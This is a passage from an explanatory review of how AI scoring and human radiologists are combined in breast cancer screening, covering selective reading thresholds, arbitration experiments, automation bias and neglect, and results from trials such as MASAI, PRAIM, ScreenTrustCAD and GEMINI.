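If human readers add a few cancers per 10,000 examinations, a service might try to have them read only the examinations where they are likely to make a difference. The usual method sets two thresholds, $t_1$ and $t_2$, on the AI's score $s$:

$$\text{result} = \begin{cases} \text{normal} & \text{if } s < t_1 \\ \text{human readers decide} & \text{if } t_1 \le s \le t_2 \\ \text{recall} & \text{if } s > t_2 \end{cases}$$

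*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, described earlier, tested an early version of this approach, in which scores outside the two thresholds count as confident. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed a related method that learns from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to defer to a clinician. Verboom and colleagues later tested "hybrid reading", in which the AI's confidence determines whether radiologists read the images, on 41,469 examinations.

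Frazer and colleagues compared this approach directly with giving every examination to a person. Their results also allow a comparison with the AI alone.

| Arrangement (149,105 examinations) | Cancers found | More than AI alone | False recalls | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 997 | – | About 5,900 | 0 |
| AI and one reader, with arbitration | 1,094 | 97 | 5,507 | 160,132 |
| AI decides confident cases, two readers the rest | 1,086 | 89 | 5,082 | 59,453 |
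| AI assigns one or two readers | 1,026 | 29 | 6,286 | 166,292 |

When the AI decided the cases in which it was confident, people read about 19% of examinations. They still found 89 additional cancers, nearly as many as when someone read every examination. This was one additional cancer per 670 human reads, compared with one per 1,650 when the AI replaced a single reader. This arrangement also produced the fewest false recalls, and it needed no simulated arbiter because the original decisions were available for every case that people read.

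The last arrangement saved fewer reads and found fewer cancers because the AI made no decisions itself. It only selected which women got two readers, and 90% of examinations had a single reader. This simulation assumed that the readers didn't see the AI's result. Frazer and colleagues estimate that the arrangement would have matched ordinary double reading if the readers had seen the result and changed their decisions in 15% of the cases where it correctly contradicted them.

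The Norwegian study shows why selective reading can save so much work. The next table groups the study's examinations by the score the AI uses to identify normal cases. The last column assumes two reads per examination and excludes consensus meetings.

| AI score, from least suspicious | Examinations | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | Human reads per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
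| Lowest 50% | 508,604 | 21 | 342 | 48,400 |
| Next 20% | 203,442 | 86 | 283 | 4,700 |
| Next 10% | 101,721 | 93 | 213 | 2,200 |
| Next 10% | 101,721 | 223 | 278 | 900 |
| Highest 10% | 101,721 | 5,554 | 696 | 37 |

Suppose the AI cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations by itself and recalled the highest-scoring 3%. The recalled examinations would contain 4,871 of the 5,977 cancers that people had found at screening. People would read the remaining 27% or so, where they could find 999 (about 90%) of the other 1,106 cancers.

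These estimates assume that people would read the uncertain cases just as they had read them among thousands of easy ones. In the new arrangement, the proportion of cancers among the cases they read would rise or fall depending on the thresholds, and they would know that the AI had been unsure. Either could change how readily they recall women. Frazer and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation didn't account for the changed mix of cases.

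### Errors the AI makes confidently

In that Norwegian example, the selective rule would let the AI clear the examinations with the remaining 107 cancers found at screening, without any human reading them. Two radiologists had rated 12 of those cancers at least 3 on a five-point scale, which means intermediate suspicion or higher. A second reader is most useful for cancers like these 12, which people noticed but the AI scored as normal.

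If a screening service uses only the AI's score to decide which images people read, they can correct some of its errors on images it can't classify confidently. But if the AI doesn't detect a tumour at all, it gives the image a low score, just as it does for a healthy breast, and the service can't tell that someone should look at it.

Better-calibrated scores wouldn't solve the problem of cancers in examinations that the AI scores as low risk. Among the 70% of Norwegian examinations with the lowest scores, 732 of about 712,000 had a cancer found at screening or before the next screen. A perfectly calibrated AI could assign a 0.1% chance of cancer to all of these examinations and be right on average, but that score wouldn't distinguish the 732 from the rest. Combining several networks and referring cases where they disagree can also fail, because all the networks can miss the same tumour.

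The cancers with low scores weren't mainly harmless ones either. Of the 107, 91 were invasive, with a median diameter of 10 mm, and about 17% of those with a recorded grade were grade 3, the most aggressive. The invasive ones most often appeared as an asymmetry between the breasts, while the cancers with the highest scores most often appeared as a mass with spiky edges. The AI seems to have given its highest scores to cancers that looked typical, while a few less obvious ones scored as low as normal images.

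Whether people should read the low-scoring examinations depends on what else they could do with the time. Reading the lowest-scoring 70% twice takes about 1.42 million reads to find those 107 cancers, or 13,300 reads per cancer. For the lowest-scoring half alone, it takes about 48,400 reads per cancer. If the AI always performed as it did in these records, few services short of radiologists would have them do this reading.

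A more practical reason for some human reading is to check that the AI still works after an update or a change of equipment. But a random sample of cleared examinations would contain very few cancers. Rereading 1% of Norway's lowest-scoring 70% would mean checking about 7,100 examinations, including about one cancer that the original readers had found. If a fault made the AI miss ten times as many of these cancers, the sample would contain about 11, which people might notice. But those examinations come from ten centres over 18 years. An average centre checking 1% would reread about 40 cleared examinations a year, and even with the fault it would come across a missed cancer of this kind only about once in 16 years on average.

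## Experiments on how people review an AI's opinion

Researchers who simulate AI reading on past records have to guess what an arbiter would have decided about a woman whom only the AI flagged. Warren and colleagues had readers make those decisions. From the records of 50,000 women at two London screening centres, they kept the 45,602 whose images the AI could process and whose outcomes were clear. For the same women, they compared the opinions of the two original readers with an arrangement in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, two people from a group of 22 readers reviewed the case together and decided whether to recall the woman. The group made 8,732 of these decisions, 5,283 of them in the AI arrangement.

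The 22 arbiters' decisions did not affect patients. They looked at the current and earlier mammograms first, then at the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes, so they knew which opinion came from software. Only one had used AI before. The others were given a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases with answers.

In the table, the "before" columns count a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her.

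| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancers found at that screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity for interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity for cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity for all cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
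| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

After arbitration, the person and the AI did no worse than two people on sensitivity or specificity, within the study's margin of five percentage points. Before arbitration, the person and the AI had flagged about 473 of the 723 cancers, 70 more than the two people had, but that lead fell to 9 after arbitration.

Most of the lost cancers were ones that nobody had diagnosed at the time of the screen, and the arbiters seem to have been unable to tell women with these cancers from healthy women. In the AI arrangement, arbiters upheld the recall of 25% of the flagged women whose cancers surfaced later and 27% of the flagged healthy women. With two human readers, the figures were 41% and 40%. Arbiters did much better with cancers that the service had found at that screen, but still dismissed about 7% of them in both arrangements.

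### What people added to Google's AI

The same figures can be used to estimate how the AI would have done without a human reader. It marked at least one suspicious area in 94.3% of the women with screen-detected cancers and in 28.3% of those whose cancers were found later, or about 437 women with cancer in all. It also flagged 3,124 healthy women.

| | AI alone | AI, first reader and arbiters | Difference |
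|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged for recall | About 437 | About 356 | −81 |
| Healthy women recalled | 3,124 | About 1,420 | About −1,700 |

The first reader flagged about 36 cancers that the AI had missed, but the arbiters kept only about 12 of them. They also dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged. This falls far short of the break-even point for arbitration calculated earlier, so the human readers reduced the number of cancers flagged, but they spared about 21 healthy women a recall for each cancer lost.

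The loss of 81 cancers is probably overstated. About half of the AI's flags on later cancers were in the wrong place, and a recall for a harmless area might not have led anyone to the tumour. Counting only the later cancers that the AI located correctly lowers its total to about 390 and the loss to about 33. Only about 7 of the 81 were cancers that the service found at that screen. A stricter operating point would also have prevented some of the 1,700 false recalls without using anyone's time, so human review can't be credited with preventing all of them.

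### Why arbiters dismissed correct findings

Warren and colleagues examined the 93 dismissed cancers, 84 of which had a known location. In 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer. In 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas, in 4 it had found one of several cancers, and in the remaining 36 it had marked only the wrong place. An arbiter who dismissed a harmless marked area in one of those 36 women was right about that area, even though the woman had cancer.

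The other dismissals are harder to excuse, but there are some likely reasons. The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, and a true mark is easier to dismiss when it comes with false ones. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the women arbitrated in the AI arrangement. The AI didn't use earlier images, so if an area looked the same three years before, the arbiters had a sensible reason to overrule it, but they would have missed slow-growing cancers this way.

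Readers also had little trust in the AI. By the end, 15 of the 21 who completed a survey "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and only one trusted it more than moderately. Twelve said it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications. Readers were never told which women had cancer, so they could not find out when their suspicion was misplaced. Warren and colleagues suggest that this feedback would help, as would showing the AI's confidence in each mark.

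### When the second reader has the last word

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* removed the arbiter, so the second reader's decision was final. The first reader, either the AI or one of five radiologists, marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist could accept, delete or add marks. Four second readers each read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For every case, the researchers randomised whether the first marks came from the AI or a person, and whether the second reader knew which. All marks appeared as identical boxes. Counting each breast separately, this gave 1,760 readings.

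| First reader | Stage | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | First read alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI | After the second reader | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | First read alone | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist | After the second reader | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The article's abstract gives 85.2%, 79.5% and 80.8% as the AI's performance, but the results section gives them as the final figures after human review. The arithmetic supports the results section, because the final figures across all 1,760 readings (87.8%, 81.6% and 82.9%) are almost exactly the averages of the two "after" rows, as they should be if the AI went first half the time.

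Some of the article's figures are inconsistent. Its cross-table of first and second reads implies that first readers had an overall specificity of 71.7%, but an even mix of the AI and the radiologists should give about 78%. Its table of missed cancers lists 8 for the AI, but a sensitivity of 83.6% implies about 15. It seems safe to conclude that the second reader removed many of the AI's false alarms and hardly raised its sensitivity, but the exact size of either effect is less certain.

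The second reader added 6.4 percentage points of sensitivity to a human first reader but only 1.6 to an equally sensitive AI. The gap arose because second readers rejected 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked and none that a radiologist had marked. About 184 of the AI-first readings were of breasts with cancer, so these rejections lowered sensitivity by roughly seven percentage points. If the second readers had accepted the 13 cancers, the AI and second reader together would have reached a sensitivity of about 92%.

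Six of the 13 dismissals happened when the reader didn't know that the marks came from an AI, so hostility to machines doesn't fully explain the dismissals. The readers may have recognised the AI's style anyway, since it marked many benign calcifications. Most of the dismissed findings were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm.

Second readers agreed with the first on 80% of readings when the AI went first and 93% when a radiologist did. Some of the extra disagreement was useful. After controlling for whether the first read was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI went first. The article's explanation is that second readers scrutinized the AI more, but the comparison doesn't control for how convincing the errors were, and the AI's may have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large,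 plainly benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

The evidence on disclosure is clearer because the researchers randomised whether second readers were told who had read the images first. Second readers corrected an error in 13.6% of readings when they weren't told and 19.1% when they were. These are percentages of all readings, not of errors. The reported test statistic is consistent with 60 corrections in 440 readings without disclosure and 84 in 440 with it. Readers were about as likely to dismiss a correct AI finding either way, doing so six times when they weren't told and seven times when they were. Telling them who went first therefore seems worthwhile, though 13 dismissals are too few to rule out that it makes them dismiss more correct findings.

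The readers were probably more suspicious than usual, because well over a third of the women had cancer and no earlier mammograms were available. At a realistic cancer rate, the same readers would have recalled 20.8% of women after an AI first read and 16.8% after a human one, several times the rate of any European service described so far. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

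### Deference and distrust

In both experiments people mostly erred by rejecting the AI too often. Earlier researchers worried more that people would accept its opinion too often. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, showed radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Readers at every level of experience rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Bernstein and colleagues (2023) similarly found that radiologists reading chest X-rays missed more lung cancers when an AI had wrongly called the image normal.

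According to Radiology Today, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, calls deferring too much to the AI "automation bias" and dismissing its valid findings "automation neglect." As in the earlier example of a reader who sees the AI's marks, deference increases the number of findings that both the reader and the AI miss, while distrust makes readers discard the AI's correct detections. Telling readers to change how much they trust the AI reduces one problem but risks increasing the other.

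How readers treat an AI's opinion can change with experience. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed, radiologists came to reject far fewer of the blood clots the AI flagged, and they agreed with it on 97% of the scans it called clear. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, but a few more missed clots might not show up in mortality figures. Warren's readers were nearly all new to AI and may have been at the start of a similar change.

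In a much larger experiment outside medicine, people deferred to AI. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks in six domains, such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. On 12.7% of all items, groups of three people working unaided were right and one AI model was wrong. The groups' errors correlated at 0.41 with the models' errors, compared with 0.60 between two models. But when people had help from an AI, their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell from about 36% to 21%, while their overall accuracy hardly changed. Rules for choosing between the human and AI answers did no better on average than using whichever source was more accurate. The raters were online workers, and the comparison between aided and unaided groups wasn't randomised, so the figures don't transfer to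 radiologists.

### Treating the AI as an independent witness

Agarwal and colleagues studied how radiologists combine an AI's opinion with their own. They hired 180 radiologists through companies that supply remote readers to hospitals. The radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some read the same X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart.

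The AI's help did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, even though the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them. Their estimates moved towards its predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. Its help improved their diagnoses when it was confident and made them worse when it was unsure. It also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who had been uncertain and worsened those of radiologists who had been certain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

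To see what went wrong, write $h$ for the reader's own finding and $a$ for the AI's. By Bayes' rule, the odds of cancer after both opinions are:

$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid h,a)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid h,a)} = \frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid h)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid h)} \times \frac{P(a\mid \text{cancer},h)}{P(a\mid \text{healthy},h)}$$

The last fraction is the weight of the AI's opinion for someone who already knows $h$. A reader who neglects correlation leaves $h$ out of the fraction and so treats the AI's opinion as independent of $h$. A reader who undervalues the AI moves the fraction towards 1, the value at which the AI's opinion would have no effect. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists did both.

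The earlier invented example shows how these mistakes interact. In it, the AI misses 20% of cancers, the reader misses 25%, and their errors overlap. The last column uses the square root of the AI's weight, so that the AI's evidence counts at half strength.

| Opinions | True chance of cancer | If the reader treats the AI as independent | If the reader also gives it half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
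| Both flag | 26% | 60% | 29% |
| Only the AI flags | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Only the reader flags | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Neither flags | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.07% |

When the reader and the AI agree, the two mistakes largely cancel out. When they disagree, which is the only time a second opinion can change anything, the reader gives the AI's finding about a third of the weight it deserves and his or her own about three times too much.

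Agarwal and colleagues prove that undervaluing the AI's opinion can't by itself make a reader do worse, since a reader who gives it too little weight still gains a little from it. Ignoring the correlation between the AI's opinion and the reader's own can do harm, because the reader then counts the same evidence twice. Training that only persuaded radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their readings worse.

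The study is limited by its reference standard, which came from five other radiologists because most of these chest diseases have no definitive test. If all the radiologists shared an error that the AI didn't make, the AI's correct reading would have counted as wrong.

### Votes compared with an independence benchmark

If seeing an AI's opinion draws people towards the same errors, voting should help a group less when everyone in it has seen that opinion. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first of two experiments, 336 trainees judged whether lung nodules on 30 CT scans were cancer. The correct answers came from surgery or three years of follow-up. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. Trainees had its help during a short training workshop, during the test, during both or during neither.

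The researchers then formed every possible group of three people within each condition and took each group's majority vote. They compared the vote's accuracy with a benchmark, the accuracy the same three people would achieve if their errors were independent. This benchmark comes from putting each person's accuracy into the earlier formula for a majority of three.

| AI help | One trainee | Vote of three | Benchmark | Shortfall |
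|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| Test only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Trainees who could see the AI's opinion during the test made fewer errors than those without AI, and they shared fewer errors than that drop alone would explain. Without AI, an average of 47 of the 83 others in the group also made each mistake, about 1.8 times as many as if errors fell on scans at random. With AI during the test, the average was 26, about 1.3 times as many as if errors were random.

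The trainees' behaviour helps explain this. Those who had the AI only during the test overruled it two-thirds of the time when it was wrong, so their errors weren't concentrated on the five scans it got wrong. But they also overruled it on 23% of the scans it got right. Rejecting correct answers lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, while accepting wrong ones lowered it by less than 6. Rejecting correct answers was also the main failing of Warren's experienced arbiters, although the trainees were novices who had been offered a cash prize for the best scores and warned that the AI made mistakes.

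Even with the AI's help, the average trainee never matched its score of 83.3%, so review by one trainee made the result worse on average. But a vote of three trainees who had used the AI in both phases and judged separately beat its score by more than five percentage points. Voting reduces the effect of distrust because three people seldom reject the same correct answer.

In the second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had the AI for the first 15 scans but not for the next 15. On those later scans they scored 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI, and their votes fell half as far below the benchmark. A third group saw only the nodule's location and the AI's probability during training. They improved individually, but their votes fell slightly further below the benchmark than those of trainees without AI. Teaching everyone from the same AI examples may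 therefore make people more accurate but also make their judgments more alike.

The ranking of the conditions is less certain than the article suggests. He and colleagues tested differences in the shortfall on 5,000 random regroupings of the same trainees and scans, so the tiny p-values reflect the number of regroupings. The gap between 5.1 and 6.4 points could easily disappear with another 30 scans. The experiments also measured overlap between people who had used an AI, not between a person and the AI.

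### The case for separate roles

If people combine an AI's opinion with their own this badly, it may be better for either the AI or a person to read each case alone. When Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to divide their cases, most went to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few went to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Radiologists also took longer to read cases when they could see the prediction.

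Rajpurkar, a co-author of that study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol turned this into a general proposal in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. Rajpurkar says radiologists are now "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it." *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the editorial's three models. In the first, the AI does the early work, such as gathering context from patient records, and the radiologist interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist goes first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the rest get both.

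Only the third model changes who decides whether an image shows cancer, and it is close to the selective reading described earlier. Nobody reviews the cases the AI decides, which avoids deference and distrust but also means that nobody can correct the AI's confident errors. Rajpurkar has also proposed showing AI help only to clinicians who are unsure, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. That fits the chest X-ray results, in which help harmed the performance of radiologists who had been certain. In screening, however, a radiologist who has overlooked a tumour usually feels certain that the image is normal, and so would never see the AI mark that could have corrected the oversight.

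*Beyond autonomy* argues instead that medicine needs AI "teammates", not AI doctors. Its evidence includes a study in which skilled clinicians became much less accurate with AI because they gave up correct opinions when the AI disagreed. But this finding supports keeping the clinician's and the AI's opinions separate at least as well as it supports teamwork, since clinicians can't defer to an opinion they haven't seen. One of the paper's examples of teamwork, software that prepares the material for cancer case meetings, would also fit Rajpurkar and Topol's first model, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

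A better objection to dividing cases between radiologists and AI is that two readings of the same image can be valuable if a fixed rule combines them. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested four radiologists before and after they saw an AI's interpretation. Seeing it improved their results, but a union of the radiologist's and the AI's opinions did better than either the assisted radiologists or the AI alone. With four readers, this result is only suggestive, but it separates the value of a second reading from the harm done when one reader reviews the other's opinion.

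In screening, however, acting on every flag means recalling many more healthy people. In Warren and colleagues' study, recalling every woman flagged by either the first reader or the AI would have caught about 117 more cancers than arbitration did, counting those that surfaced later. It would also have recalled almost 3,900 more healthy women, or about 33 for each extra cancer.

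## Trials and live services

The readers in those experiments knew that no patient depended on their decisions. In a trial or a live service, these decisions determine who has further tests. Most studies in these settings measure the effect of replacing reading by two people with AI-supported reading. Two also recorded each reader's opinion separately, which makes it possible to estimate what people added to the AI.

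### AI-supported reading compared with two people

MASAI offers the best evidence that dropping some human reads is safe, because its researchers randomised 105,934 Swedish women and then waited to see how many developed interval cancers. Half the women had ordinary double reading, while for the other half the AI's risk band determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy results, and the detection rates come from a systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

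| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported arrangement therefore narrowly met the 20% limit, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

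Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from extra cancers found at screening. Per 1,000 women, the AI-supported group had 1.4 more of these and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If its interval cancer rate had matched the control group's, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screen, and a few might never have caused illness. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, so the gain didn't simply come from finding more of the earliest and least threatening disease.

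Radiologists read every examination in both groups, so the trial has no result for the AI alone and can't show how much the radiologists contributed. Sorting the cancers by risk band wouldn't show this either, because the radiologists saw the AI's results and may have read low-risk and high-risk examinations differently.

MASAI also made two changes at once. It removed the second reader from about 90% of examinations, which cut screen reading by 44%, and it showed the remaining readers what the AI had found. Showing readers the AI's findings could have added more cancer detections than removing the second reader lost. To measure what the second reader would have added, a trial would need another group in which every examination had AI support and two readers.

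PRAIM studied AI-supported reading in everyday German screening and included 463,094 women. Two radiologists must read each mammogram independently there, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, and 17.9% of the women recalled with AI had cancer, compared with 14.9% of those recalled without it.

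PRAIM was an observational study, without random allocation. The women whose radiologists used AI may have had a different risk of cancer, attended sites with newer machines or had more skilled readers. Researchers can adjust for such differences if they recorded them, but even a very large sample doesn't remove unrecorded differences. The 17.6% increase in detection also had a wide confidence interval, from 5.5% to 30%. PRAIM has no result for the AI alone because radiologists used it as an aid.

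The same review reports a similar improvement in a live Danish service. With AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third. The review describes this as Denmark's national programme, but *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* places it in the Capital Region. Women weren't randomised, so other changes in the service could have contributed to the improvement.

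In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, radiologists in the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without. This comparison measures what AI adds to a human reader, not what a human reader adds to AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, AI-STREAM and ScreenTrustCAD into a detection ratio of 1.13, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. Of the three, only ScreenTrustCAD has a result for AI without a first human reader.

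### Trials that recorded separate opinions

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI separately read the mammograms of more than 55,500 women in Stockholm. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 German study, used the same design for 15,356 women at six sites of one screening unit. Because any reader's flag sent a woman to the consensus meeting, the researchers could work out which cancers would still have been found, and which women still recalled, if only some of the readers' flags had counted.

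The cancer counts for ScreenTrustCAD come from Karolinska Institutet (2023), and the Swedish recall figures are calculated from the rates in Sossavi and colleagues' review, quoted earlier.

| Opinions used | Cancers, Sweden | Recalls, Sweden | Cancers, Germany | Recalls, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 | About 860 | 102 | 424 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | About 1,555 | 110 | 704 |
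| Two radiologists | 250 | About 1,625 | 105 | 689 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | – | 115 | 838 |

(The German figures for one radiologist are averages across ten readers. The article gives 110 cancers in one place and 111 in another.)

The German study's main result is that adding the AI to two radiologists raised detection from 0.68% to 0.75% of women, or by 10 cancers. Its table also shows what radiologists add to the AI. One radiologist and the AI together found 8 more cancers than the AI alone and recalled 280 more women. In Sweden, they found 15 more cancers and recalled about 695 more women. Per 10,000 women, that is about 5 cancers and 182 recalls in Germany, compared with the 3 and 125 calculated earlier for Sweden. Both radiologists and the AI together found 13 more cancers than the AI alone in Germany and 23 more in Sweden.

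One radiologist added to the AI found extra cancers but also caused many false recalls, about 45 per extra cancer in Sweden and 34 in Germany. In both countries, two radiologists reading without AI caused between 5 and 6 false recalls per cancer found. The first reader of a mammogram, whether a person or an AI, finds the obvious cancers, so the second reader has mostly difficult ones left to find.

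These comparisons are fairer to the AI than most studies of past records, because its flags could lead to a biopsy. But the table leaves out cancers in women who weren't recalled, because the German study didn't follow women for long enough to count interval cancers and the Swedish figures include only cancers that the trial detected.

### The people behind the "AI alone" result

The "AI alone" results in Sossavi and colleagues' table include human work, because people reviewed the AI's flags at a consensus meeting before recalling anyone. In the German study, the meeting consisted of the two readers and a programme director, who could see the AI's output and earlier mammograms.

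The German totals are detailed enough to separate the women by who had flagged them.

| Who flagged the woman | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 | 92 |
| Only the AI | 861 | 149 | 10 |
| Only one or both radiologists | 1,041 | 414 | 13 |

If every AI flag had led to a recall, the service would have recalled 1,223 women, or 8% of those screened. The consensus meeting reduced this to 424. Having a radiologist also read all 15,356 examinations found about 8 more cancers and led to about 280 more recalls. On these figures, people helped healthy women far more by reviewing the AI's flags than they helped women with cancer by reading every image, and the reviews covered less than a tenth as many examinations.

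Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the 799 women whom the meeting cleared after an AI flag had cancer. The arbitration experiments suggest that some did, which would make the human veto less safe than it looks. Those at the meeting also knew when a radiologist had flagged the same woman as the AI. Without the radiologists' opinions, they might have cleared some of the 92 women with cancer whom both had flagged.

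The meeting recalled 40% of the women whom only radiologists had flagged and 17% of those whom only the AI had flagged, although about 1.2% of each group were found to have cancer. Among the women recalled, cancer was about twice as common in those flagged by the AI (6.7% compared with 3.1%), but these percentages are based on only 23 cancers.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found the same pattern in Sweden. Among women recalled by the consensus discussion, cancer was more common after an AI flag than after a radiologist's. The AI's flags may have been better, or the radiologists in the discussion may have been more sceptical of them. If they recall women for only the AI's most convincing findings but are more lenient with their colleagues' findings, a larger share of the AI-flagged recalls will turn out to be cancer, but some women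 with less obvious cancers will not be recalled.

Fredrik Strand, ScreenTrustCAD's senior author, said in AuntMinnie's article *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads". His trial supports this for first reads that are followed by a human consensus meeting. It didn't test an AI whose flags lead directly to recall.

### Which cancers the German radiologists added

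Counting every cancer equally could understate what radiologists contributed by finding the 13 cancers that the AI missed. Eleven of the 13 were invasive, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many breast cancer drugs target. The AI had given low scores to three of those four. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found belonged to a generally slow-growing type.

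The numbers are too small to show that AI is worse than people at finding aggressive cancers. The AI found 8 of the study's 12 triple-negative cancers, and an average radiologist would have found about 10. For all the faster-growing types together, the AI's sensitivity was 87.5% and the average radiologist's was 90%. The MASAI results are somewhat reassuring. The AI-supported group had 43 interval cancers outside the slow-growing category, compared with 59 in the control group, even though most examinations in the AI-supported group had only one human reader.

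Some of the radiologists' contribution might also come from changing which cases the AI sends to consensus. Seven of the invasive cancers that the AI missed had scored 9, just below the operating point of 10, and the AI had classed six of these as masses. The researchers calculated that if masses scoring 9 had gone to consensus and weakly suspicious calcifications scoring 10 had not, the AI's detections would have risen from 102 to 107 and its consensus cases from 1,223 to 1,759. Adding a radiologist raises the totals to 110 cancers and 1,848 consensus cases, but requires 15,356 more reads.

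The researchers devised that rule after seeing which cancers the AI had missed, so it would perform less well in a new group of women. Still, it shows why the value of a human reader depends on what else the service could change.

Software updates can have a similar effect. The German study and MASAI both used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, close to the 88.7% in the German study, and the newer version gave the top score to 93.5%. If the newer version had performed as well in Germany without flagging many more women, the radiologists would have had 7 or 8 cancers to add instead of 13. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the update did little to help find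 the cancers that people also miss.

### What reviewers did with the AI's extra flags

The GEMINI study in Scotland tested what people do when an AI's result differs from that of a finished double reading. All 10,889 women first had routine screening, including any arbitration. The software then flagged for recall 1,345 women, about one in eight, whom the service had not recalled. Two or three people reviewed each of these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

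The reviewers dismissed the other 1,290 flags, mostly within 30 seconds. In 54% of these cases, earlier mammograms showed that the area hadn't noticeably changed. In another 30%, the area looked benign, and in 7% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. Future software that was given the earlier mammograms would probably flag fewer unchanged areas, so people would have fewer flags to dismiss.

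Four of the 11 women with cancer had already been through arbitration, so at least one person had presumably suspected something, and the arbiters had dismissed it. For these women, the AI prompted people to reconsider a dismissed finding rather than notice an overlooked one.

These extra reviews measure what the AI added to human reading. They also show the effect of the human veto, since recalling all 1,345 women would have nearly quadrupled the service's recall rate of 4.5%. As with the German consensus meeting, nobody yet knows how many of the dismissed women had cancer. The three-year follow-up is still to come.

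One of GEMINI's simulations comes closer to measuring what a second human reader adds. The AI replaced the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader both cleared a woman, and everyone else had the usual two readers. With the AI at a sensitive operating point, this would have found all 106 cancers that routine screening found, with 12% fewer recalls and 37% less reading work. So when the first reader and the AI had both cleared a woman, the second person's reading led to about 60 recalls and found no cancers.

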